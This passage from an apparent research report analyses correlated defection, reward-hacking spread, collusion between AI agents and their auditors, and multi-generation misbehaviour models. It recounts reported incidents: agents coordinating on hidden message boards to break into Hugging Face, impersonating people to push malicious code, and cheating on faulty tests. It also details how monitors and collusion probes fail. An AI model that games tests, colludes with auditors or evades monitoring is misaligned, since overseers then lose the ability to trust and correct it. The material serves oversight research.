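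Over many years, the shared trigger does the complaints department no more harm than independent defection does, if the company survives the day the copies defect together. The trigger does much more harm to the shared notes, because so many defections in one day overwhelm the checking. But where one defection is already a disaster, it is better for all the defections to happen on the same day.

### What correlated audits are worth

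Real fleets probably lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how much more alike the members of one group are than members of different groups. Here, a group is all the instances running on the same day. If one of them defects, the chance that another, picked at random, also defects that day is

f + ρ(1 − f)

If each instance defects with probability f and the correlation between any two instances is ρ, the chance that one defects given that another has is f + ρ(1 − f). This equals f when ρ = 0 and 100% when ρ = 1. With f at 0.1% and ρ at 0.01, it is 1.1%. Even this small correlation greatly increases the variation in the number of defectors, because correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of instances. In a fleet of a million, the standard deviation rises from 32 to about 3,200.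 Most days would have fewer defectors than the average of 1,000, and a few would have many thousands.

The same factor reduces the value of audits. For estimating the long-run average, n correlated audits are worth only

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.01, 6,000 audits are worth about 98. The effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, a limit that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives for people's ratings of AI answers. Even a million audits would therefore be worth no more than 100. They would show very precisely what the fleet did that day, but not what it does on other days.

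This calculation assumes that all 6,000 audits belong to one group and that every pair in it is equally correlated. That would be true if auditors did them all on one day. If they instead examined 200 actions a day for 30 days, and conditions varied independently from day to day, the group size would be 200 and the 6,000 audits would be as informative as about 2,000 independent ones, roughly twenty times as informative as doing them all on one day.

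Correlation also weakens the evidence from clean audits. With a detection probability d of 0.5, 6,000 independent clean audits put an upper bound of 0.1% on f. Treating them as only 98 independent audits raises the bound to about 6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this substitution as a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which lets the rate vary from group to group. That model gives a bound of about 0.9% here, still nine times the bound for independent audits.

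Neither bound covers a rare trigger that affects every copy. In that case ρ is 1, so auditing many copies on the same day reveals no more than auditing one. If the trigger occurs on one day in a thousand, auditors would have to sample daily for about 3,000 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

No one seems to have published an estimate of ρ for defection, but related behaviour suggests 0.01 may be too low. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 for three measures of how autonomous agents behaved within the same code repository. At 0.08, any number of audits from one repository would give no more information than about 12 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes on a language task, which implies an average correlation of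 roughly 0.4 between their errors.

Copies of one model can be even more alike. In the main experiment of *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, one agent handed work to another across 18,000 missions. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the correlation between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company did not weaken it further. These were failures to meet a specification, not defections, and agents that make the same mistakes won't necessarily defect together.

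### Spread from agent to agent

Anderson distinguishes two routes by which many instances can go wrong together: bad behaviour can spread between agents, or a shared environment can affect them all. Whether it spreads widely depends on R, the average number of other agents that each affected agent affects in turn. If R is below 1, each chain dies out, and s original defectors lead to about

s / (1 − R)

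affected agents in total. A thousand defectors would become 2,000 if R were 0.5, and 10,000 if it were 0.9. If R were 2, a single defector could affect a million instances in about 20 steps, provided that growth didn't slow as it ran out of unaffected ones.

The largest experiment on such spread, reported in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), used 20,111 agents. They worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could report the fault or submit honest code that failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating.

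Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 11% cheated in the first round after its code became visible, and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The small initial f, about 0.4%, was therefore a poor guide to its later value. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating that spreads on one task may not spread on the next.

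Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the team's shared record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Operators should therefore remove caught cheats from shared records, or at least hide how they worked.

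Warnings from honest agents were more effective. After one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 teammates also cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

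Agents may copy a peer's cheating because it shows them a method that works or because the group seems to approve of it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In its randomised test, agents cheated more when they had a cheating peer, and some called the practice "the team norm" although they had seen very few others do it.

Ideas, like methods, can spread between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a prompt designed to make it convert the others to a cause. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more easily. In longer chains of agents that met in pairs and then lost their context, the message often became milder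 as it passed along. The researchers had to refine their prompts over many generations to make the ideas spread, and they consider the present risk real but limited.

Agents seem most vulnerable when harmful work looks like their own unfinished task. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested this in 20 scenarios by inserting a record of unsafe work into an agent's history and telling it to continue. Agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5% of normal tasks and in 40 to 95% of tasks with the inserted record, depending on the model. They were more likely to continue unsafe work than to obey a direct request for the same harm. The researchers wrote the unsafe records with a modified model, so the results show how susceptible agents are after exposure but not how often exposure happens. No chain of infection occurred in these tests either.

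### A shared environment

Instances that never communicate can still share instructions, tools and code, so they can defect for the same reason. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams whose shared record was still empty, and 7% of agents working alone cheated in another experiment. None of these agents had seen another agent's work. The sentence did not ask for cheating, and cheating was still banned. A company that added it to every agent's prompt could raise f on tasks with faulty tests from about 7% to 44% across its whole fleet at once.

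Defection can also spread through a shared environment by a route nobody planned. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing AI agents and confirmed that one tool's default settings let supposedly separate runs pass information to each other. Cutting the receiving run's network connection prevented this. The researchers did not test whether an agent would discover the route unaided, but OpenAI's agents had already found a similar one.

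### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did from about 1,300 transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

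Roughly 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal software repository. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents shared ways to cheat on the test, divided up the work and took assignments from a few coordinators. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they thought the scoring would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the attack did not help them.

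A common cause and influence between agents both seem to have contributed to the joint defection. The common cause was a set of tasks that were probably impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In one case of influence, an agent stopped because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

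Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so an average over the whole test would have hidden a group in which nearly everyone defected. The 90% isn't the rate at which ordinary agents would join an attack, because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

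OpenAI ran these tests without its usual production safeguards, including safety classifiers and an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. Its monitors of agents' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would detect something new.

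Much about the incident remains uncertain. METR's team had six days on site and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The team could not rule out that these agents had misled it. Its assignment also did not include investigating how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication arose from training agents to work in teams, and found it became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

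### Mythos 5 in a government test

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident while testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

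In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, so 9 out of 43 is a less precise estimate than 43 independent runs would give. AISI adds that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

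AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the tests, so the first alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving AISI's systems. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour and has found no resulting harm.

In several runs, an error in the task led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, much as in OpenAI's test. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood their actions were real, or how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

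### Repairing every copy at once

Correlation can also help an operator. If all the copies defect for the same reason, catching one defection can lead to a repair that protects every copy, whereas developers would have to find and fix separate causes one by one. The repair may be simple. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave it near-total immunity to the ideas they tried to spread. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its public products could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the ExploitGym test.

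Defection from a shared trigger is also easy to detect once it starts. If all million instances defected, with an audit rate of 1% and d = 0.5, auditors would catch the first one after an average of 200 defections, which would take about 17 seconds.

These advantages are useful only if the fault appears before the damaging event, and shared weights don't determine whether it will. If every copy has the same constant 0.1% tendency to defect, the fault is present from the first day and a modest trial can find it. If the fault appears only on one day in a thousand, a 30-day trial has a 97% chance of missing it, however many instances take part. Developers might find the trigger sooner by testing unusual conditions, such as impossible tasks, broken tools and teammates that cheat. Even then, the repair may fail. *Conditional misalignment* cites experiments in which malicious behaviour tied to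 a trigger survived several kinds of further training.

Early detection also helps only if someone acts on it. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the repository in early July did not know how significant that sighting was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and agents built a new one within days. Detection within 17 seconds is also of little use if stopping the fleet takes hours. In two and a half hours, the example fleet would take about 104,000 more actions.

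An operator can limit the damage in advance by capping how many instances may take irreversible actions before a check. It could also divide the work among ten different models. If the models' triggers were independent, each trigger would affect 100,000 instances instead of a million, but triggers would occur ten times as often. The longest backlog of false notes would be about a tenth as long, but the backup service would be about ten times as likely to suffer a disaster on any given day.

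## Collusion among agents and with their auditors

Copies of one model can defect together without any agreement, but AI agents can also collude with each other or with the auditors that are supposed to check them. Such collusion defeats plans that assume agents defect independently or that audits are honest.

Suppose a second instance has to approve every action, and honest reviewers recognise every defection. If 0.1% of instances are defectors and the operator assigns reviewers at random, a defector is reviewed by another defector one time in 1,000, so only one action in a million is an approved defection. If defectors can arrange to review each other, that rises to one in 1,000, a thousandfold increase with no change in the defecting fraction f.

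A dishonest auditor files few reports, but so does an honest auditor when there is little defection. Ordering more audits from the same auditor doesn't help the operator tell the two apart.

### The price of an auditor's silence

Agarwal and colleagues mention an idea from law and economics, which is to pay enforcers so well that colluding with offenders would be irrational. The inspection game shows how much is enough. An agent that an auditor has caught will lose the sanction s if the auditor reports it, so it would pay up to s for silence. The auditor earns b for a report, so reporting is certain to be its better choice only if

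b > s

A heavier sanction reduces the number of audits a company needs but makes each one easier to corrupt. In the earlier example, s was 20 and b was 100, so the agent couldn't offer the auditor enough to stay silent. If the company raises the sanction to 400, it can deter defection by auditing just over 0.5% of actions instead of 10%, but the agent would then pay up to 400 for the auditor's silence. Any payment between 100 and 400 leaves both of them better off than a report would.

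How a company pays its auditors also affects whether they collude. An auditor that earns only a fixed fee per audit has b equal to zero, so even a tiny payment could buy its silence. The company can add a reward larger than s for each confirmed catch, which it will rarely have to pay if deterrence works. However, an agent and an auditor could then profit by staging a defection and sharing the reward, so b shouldn't be much larger than s.

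Checking the auditors also helps. Suppose a second reviewer repeats a share r of all audits and always exposes an auditor that kept silent. That auditor pays a penalty p but keeps the bribe, and the agent suffers the sanction after all. The agent will then offer at most (1 − r)s, and the auditor does better to report if

b + r × p > (1 − r) × s

If s is 400 and b is 100, the penalty has to exceed 2,600 when the reviewer repeats a tenth of audits, but only 200 when the reviewer repeats half.

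### What a bribe could be between AI models

Two AI models usually have no money to exchange, so a returned favour is a more plausible bribe. If two agents check each other's work, each can approve the other's in return, and the operator's own scheme may reward them both for doing so.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied a game of this kind. Two agents each tested a short program for bugs and then judged whether the other had done its task correctly. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only on the basis of the complete log. Logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but messages could hold only 200, so an agent could follow the rules only by rejecting the work. An agent earned 10 points if its verdict on its partner was correct and another 10 if its partner's verdict on it was correct, so accepting usually earned more points than rejecting.

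Pairs that never received rewards never accepted each other's work. Cahyono counted collusion as established once a rewarded pair had accepted each other's work twice, and selected 15 such pairs for each of three models. When the rewards continued, these pairs accepted each other's work in 83 to 100% of later episodes.

"Collusion" is a strong word for ignoring a rule that made approval impossible, and Cahyono thinks it began as a reasonable adaptation. The agents also didn't lie to protect each other in an exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna, where an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived and warned that its partner would lose 10 points if it answered "no". All 60 answers from colluding pairs were truthful, although the same agents had accepted their partner's work in 50 of 60 verdicts. Sixty truthful answers are still compatible with a lying rate of about 5%, or more,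 since they came from only ten pairs. But they suggest that auditors can use specific factual questions to learn things that agents leave out of their overall verdicts.

An auditor may also be lenient without getting anything in return. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores even after the analysis controlled for quality. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family. However, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Earlier research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models that function similarly to them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines a problem closer to auditing, in which a monitor judges the same action differently when the context implies that the monitor itself took it.

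Raising auditors' rewards doesn't prevent this kind of leniency, because no bribe is involved. It also doesn't help when an auditor shares the agent's goal and cares more about that goal than about its reward.

### How silence lowers detection

Let κ be the chance that an auditor stays silent about a defection it has recognised. The detection probability then falls from d to

d(1 − κ)

In the inspection game with the original sanction of 20, honest auditors had to examine 10% of actions to deter defection. The required rate rises to 20% if κ is 0.5 and to 100% if κ is 0.9. Above 0.9, no audit rate is enough. Collusion also makes clean audits weaker evidence. The 6,000 clean audits in the earlier example put an upper bound of 0.1% on f, but if κ is 0.9, that bound rises to 1%.

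Planting defections, the usual way to measure d, can miss κ completely. An auditor normally gains nothing by staying silent about a planted case, so it might report every one and still protect a real partner. To estimate κ, a company could plant cases in which the auditor would benefit from silence, and give the same cases to a second auditor with no stake in them. If the second auditor reports 80 out of 100 cases and the first reports 60, κ is about 25%, provided both are equally good at recognising defections.

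A second auditor helps only if it doesn't stay silent about the same cases. If two auditors act independently, the chance that at least one reports a defection is

1 − (1 − d(1 − κ))²

Two copies of one model may instead stay silent together. If they still recognise defections independently, the chance is

(1 − κ)(1 − (1 − d)²)

The table uses a d of 0.8 and a κ of 0.5.

| Auditors examining each action | Chance that at least one reports a defection |
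|---|---|
| One auditor | 40% |
| Two copies that recognise and report exactly the same cases | 40% |
| Two copies that stay silent together but recognise defections independently | 48% |
| Two independent auditors | 64% |
| Five copies that stay silent together but recognise defections independently | 50% |
| Five independent auditors | 92% |

The company can't raise the chance above 1 − κ by adding more copies. Using models from different families should help but doesn't guarantee independence, as the shared errors of the nine AI judges showed.

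### Private channels in cooperative teams

To measure collusion, researchers need to know what the team would have achieved without it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with a calculable joint score, such as assigning software tickets, scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings. It defines an agent's regret as the reward the agent missed by not making its best choice, given the others' choices. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members, so it is positive when the members do better than the rest. A language model also read the agents' messages and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. Its ratings matched the consensus of human readers about as well as an individual reader's did.

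In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it against the others. They compared teams with and without the channel for 19 models. The channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It raised the coalition's advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the pairs may have gained nothing. Eleven of the 19 models had a higher advantage with the channel, close to what chance alone would produce.

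The agents' messages were therefore a poor guide to their actions. Secrecy may not explain the change in the messages either, because the channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate. In a longer test of GPT-4.1-mini, the advantage did rise by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers had picked this model because its earlier result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

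Collusion was much clearer when the prompt told the pair to maximise their own combined reward. The coalition's advantage then rose for 15 of the 19 models. In the hospital task, coalitions told to favour themselves usually succeeded if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. The team's total performance stayed near its normal level, so an operator that tracked only total output would have missed the collusion. Agents that control shared resources therefore deserve more audits than their share of the work would suggest.

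### What collusion monitors detect

If messages are unreliable evidence, a monitor could instead use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it writes. Some published probes had separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the probes.

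The researchers ran 2,500 simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a target option. In 1,000 of the committees, some agents had secret instructions to push the target option. Another 1,476 simulations used code reviews. The researchers measured the monitors' performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

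The first of three pitfalls is scoring a discussion after the vote, when the result reveals the collusion. A rule that only checked for votes for the target scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

The second pitfall is that a probe may detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to do so. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse. A published type of probe did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Their version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed.

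The third pitfall is to assume that a probe beats monitors that read the conversation because those monitors miss evidence in it. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the conversation contained little evidence. Even a classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

To look for the decision to collude, the researchers gave all agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to follow it. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers with the instruction removed. When used as a monitor before the vote, the best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one committee in 1,000 were colluding, only about 4% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

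Probes may be more useful for detecting goals that no prompt mentions. When the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, their best probe separated those agents from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original alarm threshold, the probe also flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents, so an operator would have to recalibrate the threshold before using it.

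Nearly all the collusion in the study came from agents that were instructed to collude or were trained on the replies of instructed agents. On transcripts in which agents had begun to collude openly without instructions, the researchers' probe did no better than guessing, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89. A company would therefore need both kinds of monitor, and it can use probes only on models whose internal activations it can read.

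### Remedies from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues review how human institutions prevent collusion and propose equivalents for AI systems. Leniency has some of the clearest successes among people. If the first cartel member to confess goes free, every member has to worry that another will confess first. The truck manufacturer MAN revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while other members had to pay.

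Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested a version of this on language-model agents. Ten simulated agents competed for tasks, and two to five of them could form a ring. Each agent paid a deposit on joining, and an agent that reported its ring received the other members' deposits. The reward therefore has to satisfy

(n − 1) × deposit ≥ a member's gain from colluding

where n is the size of the ring. If colluding is worth 3,000 to each member, a deposit of 750 is enough to break a ring of five, but a ring of two requires 3,000. A single agent and its auditor form a ring of two, which makes them the most expensive kind of ring to break. If members also give each other collateral that they forfeit by reporting, the reward has to cover that loss too.

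Without deposits, every agent colluded. With a deposit of 1,000, no Gemini agents colluded, but 63% of DeepSeek agents still did, rising to 85% when reports were not anonymous. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised collusion among GPT agents from 53% to 67%.

These results show that language models can respond to leniency when their instructions describe the payoffs, but not that an agent with its own reasons to defect would care about a deposit. The experiment also assumed an honest manager that could verify reports. If the manager made mistakes, false accusations could be profitable. An accuser puts up its own deposit, so by the paper's formula, falsely accusing four agents is profitable if the manager would believe more than one in five such reports. Idowu and colleagues add that an agent can't report collusion it isn't aware of, and that overly generous rewards could make reporting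 more profitable than honest work.

Rotation is meant to stop overseers from becoming too familiar with those they oversee. Cahyono tested rotation by replacing one member of a colluding pair with a fresh agent. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work after each change.

| Change after collusion began | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
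| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents' memories wiped, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent was fully effective only if the rewards also stopped. Even then, the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, and only the newcomer's refusals prevented mutual acceptance. While rewards continued, collusion usually returned. It returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer was a different model. With newcomers of the same model, no pair colluded in the first episode after a replacement, because the newcomer always began by rejecting. Assigning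 a fresh auditor to every task might therefore work better than occasional rotation, although Cahyono didn't test this.

The 10-point penalties were a weak test of sanctions because they only cancelled what an agent earned for correctly accepting its partner's work. Removing the cause, by letting the agents send complete logs, worked best. Colluding agents then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

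Random audits have less direct evidence behind them. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), language models act as authors and reviewers for a simulated conference, and some belong to rings of five. Reviewers know that a dishonest score has a 1% chance of an audit, which leads to a two-round suspension. The expected penalty for a dishonest score is therefore only 0.02 rounds of suspension. Every reviewer faces the same 1% chance, so the experiment can't show how much a higher rate would deter them.

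Continuous monitoring has had some success. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), an overseer read the messages that sellers in a simulated market sent each other and punished collusion by limiting all their later messages to five characters. According to Cahyono, this reduced coordination.

Separation means that those under oversight don't control it. Idowu and colleagues suggest, for example, that a team that tunes agents for performance shouldn't also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. This is a rule for companies, and tests on AI agents provide little evidence about it. Nakamura and colleagues tested a separate AI monitor whose only task was to read a coalition's private channel and report collusion to the whole team. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to favour themselves, the monitor cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. It ran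 on the same model as the agents it was checking, so sharing a model doesn't always stop a monitor from reporting collusion. But this monitor had nothing to gain from the coalition, and its prompt described exactly what to report.

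## Defection that passes to later models

Audits, decision rules and incentives can hold the defecting fraction f steady among the instances of one model, but f may still rise in the next model because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. They write training code, generate training data and grade other models' answers, and faults in that work can end up in the new model.

Suppose 0.1% of a model's work is defection and each new model defects 1.5 times as often as the one before. After twelve generations, f would be about 13%. If each new model defected 0.9 times as often, f would fall to about 0.03%. The long-run outcome depends on whether this multiplier is above or below one, as it does for spread between running instances. Auditing a single model can't determine which it is. The parasitic Cape honeybee lineage is an example of a multiplier well above one.

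### Cooperative and uncooperative work

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a mathematical model of this process in *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026). The model divides the AI work that goes into building more AI into two pools. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it and it tends to make successors behave the same way. All other work is cooperative. This definition of uncooperative work is broader than defection, because an audit can flag careless work as well as deliberate sabotage. The definition applies to tasks, so one AI system can contribute to both pools.

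Uncooperative work has two sources. People and cooperative AI systems produce some of it by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. The rest comes from earlier uncooperative work, for example when a model's bad behavior gets into the next model's training data. The central estimate assumes that uncooperative work propagates exactly as well as cooperative work does.

Developers can correct only the misbehaviour they find. In the model, people and cooperative AI systems improve monitoring, while uncooperative systems develop ways to evade it. Automation also creates new blind spots as it grows, even if no system tries to hide anything. The fixed share is the fraction of all misbehaviour that developers have found and corrected.

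EleutherAI estimates that audits observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of today's AI work and catch about half of all misbehaviour, so the model starts with a true uncooperative share of 5%. Developers have fixed about 56% of what they observe, so the fixed share is 28% of all misbehaviour. The leakage rate is 0.062, meaning about 6% of the effort to produce cooperative AI produces uncooperative AI instead.

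With these values and no change in policy, the uncooperative share rises to a plateau near 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. The share crosses 10% when AI contributes about ten times as much development work as people do. If AI labour keeps doubling every five months, that would happen roughly 1.4 years after AI and human contributions become equal. The share reaches 20% more than five years after they become equal. A faster takeoff would shorten these times but leave the path otherwise unchanged, because the model measures time by the growth of AI labour.

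### Why 5% can become 25%

A simplified version of the model shows where the plateau comes from. Assume that AI does all the work, that both pools propagate equally well and that the fixed share never changes. Also assume that fixing uncooperative work turns it into cooperative work instead of destroying it. Let q be the uncooperative share, k the leakage rate and z the fixed share. (These letters have their own meanings in this section.)

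In each generation, the uncooperative pool reproduces itself, which contributes q, and the cooperative pool leaks k(1 − q). Developers fix a share z of both, so

next uncooperative share = (1 − z) × [q + k(1 − q)]

The share stops changing when the right-hand side equals q. Rearranging gives

q / (1 − q) = k × (1 − z) / z

The left-hand side is the ratio of uncooperative to cooperative work. If leakage is 0.1 and developers fix half of all misbehaviour, the ratio is 0.1, so 9% of work is uncooperative. If they fix only a quarter, the ratio is 0.3 and 23% of work is uncooperative.

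| Leakage | Uncooperative share if 25% is fixed | If 50% is fixed | If 75% is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.062 | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 9% | 3% |

With EleutherAI's leakage of 0.062 and today's fixed share of 28%, the formula gives an uncooperative share of about 14%. That share is only 5% today because, in the model, people still do about five-sixths of the development work. Their work leaks at the same rate, but it doesn't inherit the misbehaviour of existing AI systems, so it lowers the uncooperative share. This effect disappears as AI takes over the work.

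Evasion explains much of the remaining rise. In the full model, uncooperative systems reduce the fixed share to about 19% at the plateau. With that value, the simplified formula gives 21%. The rest of the gap comes from the full model's assumption that 70% of the work developers catch is destroyed, as when a filter blocks an answer, and so never adds to the cooperative pool.

The observed rate of misbehaviour rises less than the true rate. Audits catch about a third of misbehaviour at the plateau, so the observed rate would rise from 2.5% today to about 8%, while the true rate would grow fivefold.

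### When a rare trait can spread

Leakage alone can keep a small amount of misbehaviour in every generation. A trait that propagates better than cooperative behaviour is more dangerous, because it can start out very rare and keep becoming more common even after the accident that produced it has stopped.

Suppose there is no leakage and uncooperative work propagates m times as well as cooperative work, with m above 1. While the uncooperative share is small,

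next uncooperative share ≈ m × (1 − z) × q

The trait dies out only if m(1 − z) is below 1, so the fixed share has to satisfy

z > 1 − 1/m

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of a population that has to be immune to stop a disease, with m as the number of people each case would infect. Developers have to fix just over 9% of the misbehaviour if m is 1.1, more than half if m is 2, and more than 90% if m is 10.

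At today's estimated fixed share of 28%, a trait can invade if m is above about 1.39. At the plateau's share of 19%, m only has to exceed 1.23. A new trait can therefore invade more easily when the population already contains many uncooperative systems, because those systems have weakened the monitoring. Growth is slow just above the limit. At a fixed share of 28%, a rare trait doubles about every nine generations if m is 1.5, and about every two generations if m is 2.

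The average fixed share can hide a trait that is spreading. If monitors never recognise a kind of misbehaviour, its fixed share is zero, and it spreads whenever its m is above 1. An average m can also mislead. Suppose half the uncooperative pool has an m of 1.2 and the other half 0.8. The average is 1 at first, but after five generations in which developers fix both groups equally often, the group with the higher m outnumbers the other by more than seven to one and the average is about 1.15. EleutherAI acknowledges that its single uncooperative pool leaves out this kind of selection.

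### Changes that bring the share below 10%

EleutherAI tested how much one quantity would have to change, with the others at their central values, to keep the long-run share below 10%.

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI work | About half the estimate, or below 0.03 |
| Weaker propagation of uncooperative work | Less than 0.7 times as good as that of cooperative work |
| More effective monitoring | About three times as effective |
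| Faster fixing of known misbehaviour | About six times as fast |

The first two would mostly be good luck, while developers could achieve the others by spending more. Faster fixing has sharply diminishing returns. Even if developers fixed every problem as soon as they observed it, about 8% of work would remain uncooperative, because they can't fix what they don't observe. Improving monitoring as well is more efficient. By the model's equations, doubling both the effectiveness of monitoring and the speed of fixing would also bring the share down to about 8%.

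Starting with fewer uncooperative systems changes how their share approaches the plateau, but not the plateau itself. The same is true of reducing leakage from human work, because people contribute less and less of the total. A one-off fix to today's models would therefore lower the share temporarily, but it would return to 25% if later development leaked as much as before.

Much higher leakage would require far more monitoring and fixing. EleutherAI used a rate of 0.9 to represent the turning point in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI system secretly tries to make its successor loyal to itself. At that rate, holding the share to just over 10% takes a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and fixing. Under the simplified formula, developers would have to fix 89% of all misbehaviour, compared with 36% at the central estimate of leakage.

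### How well the model fits the evidence

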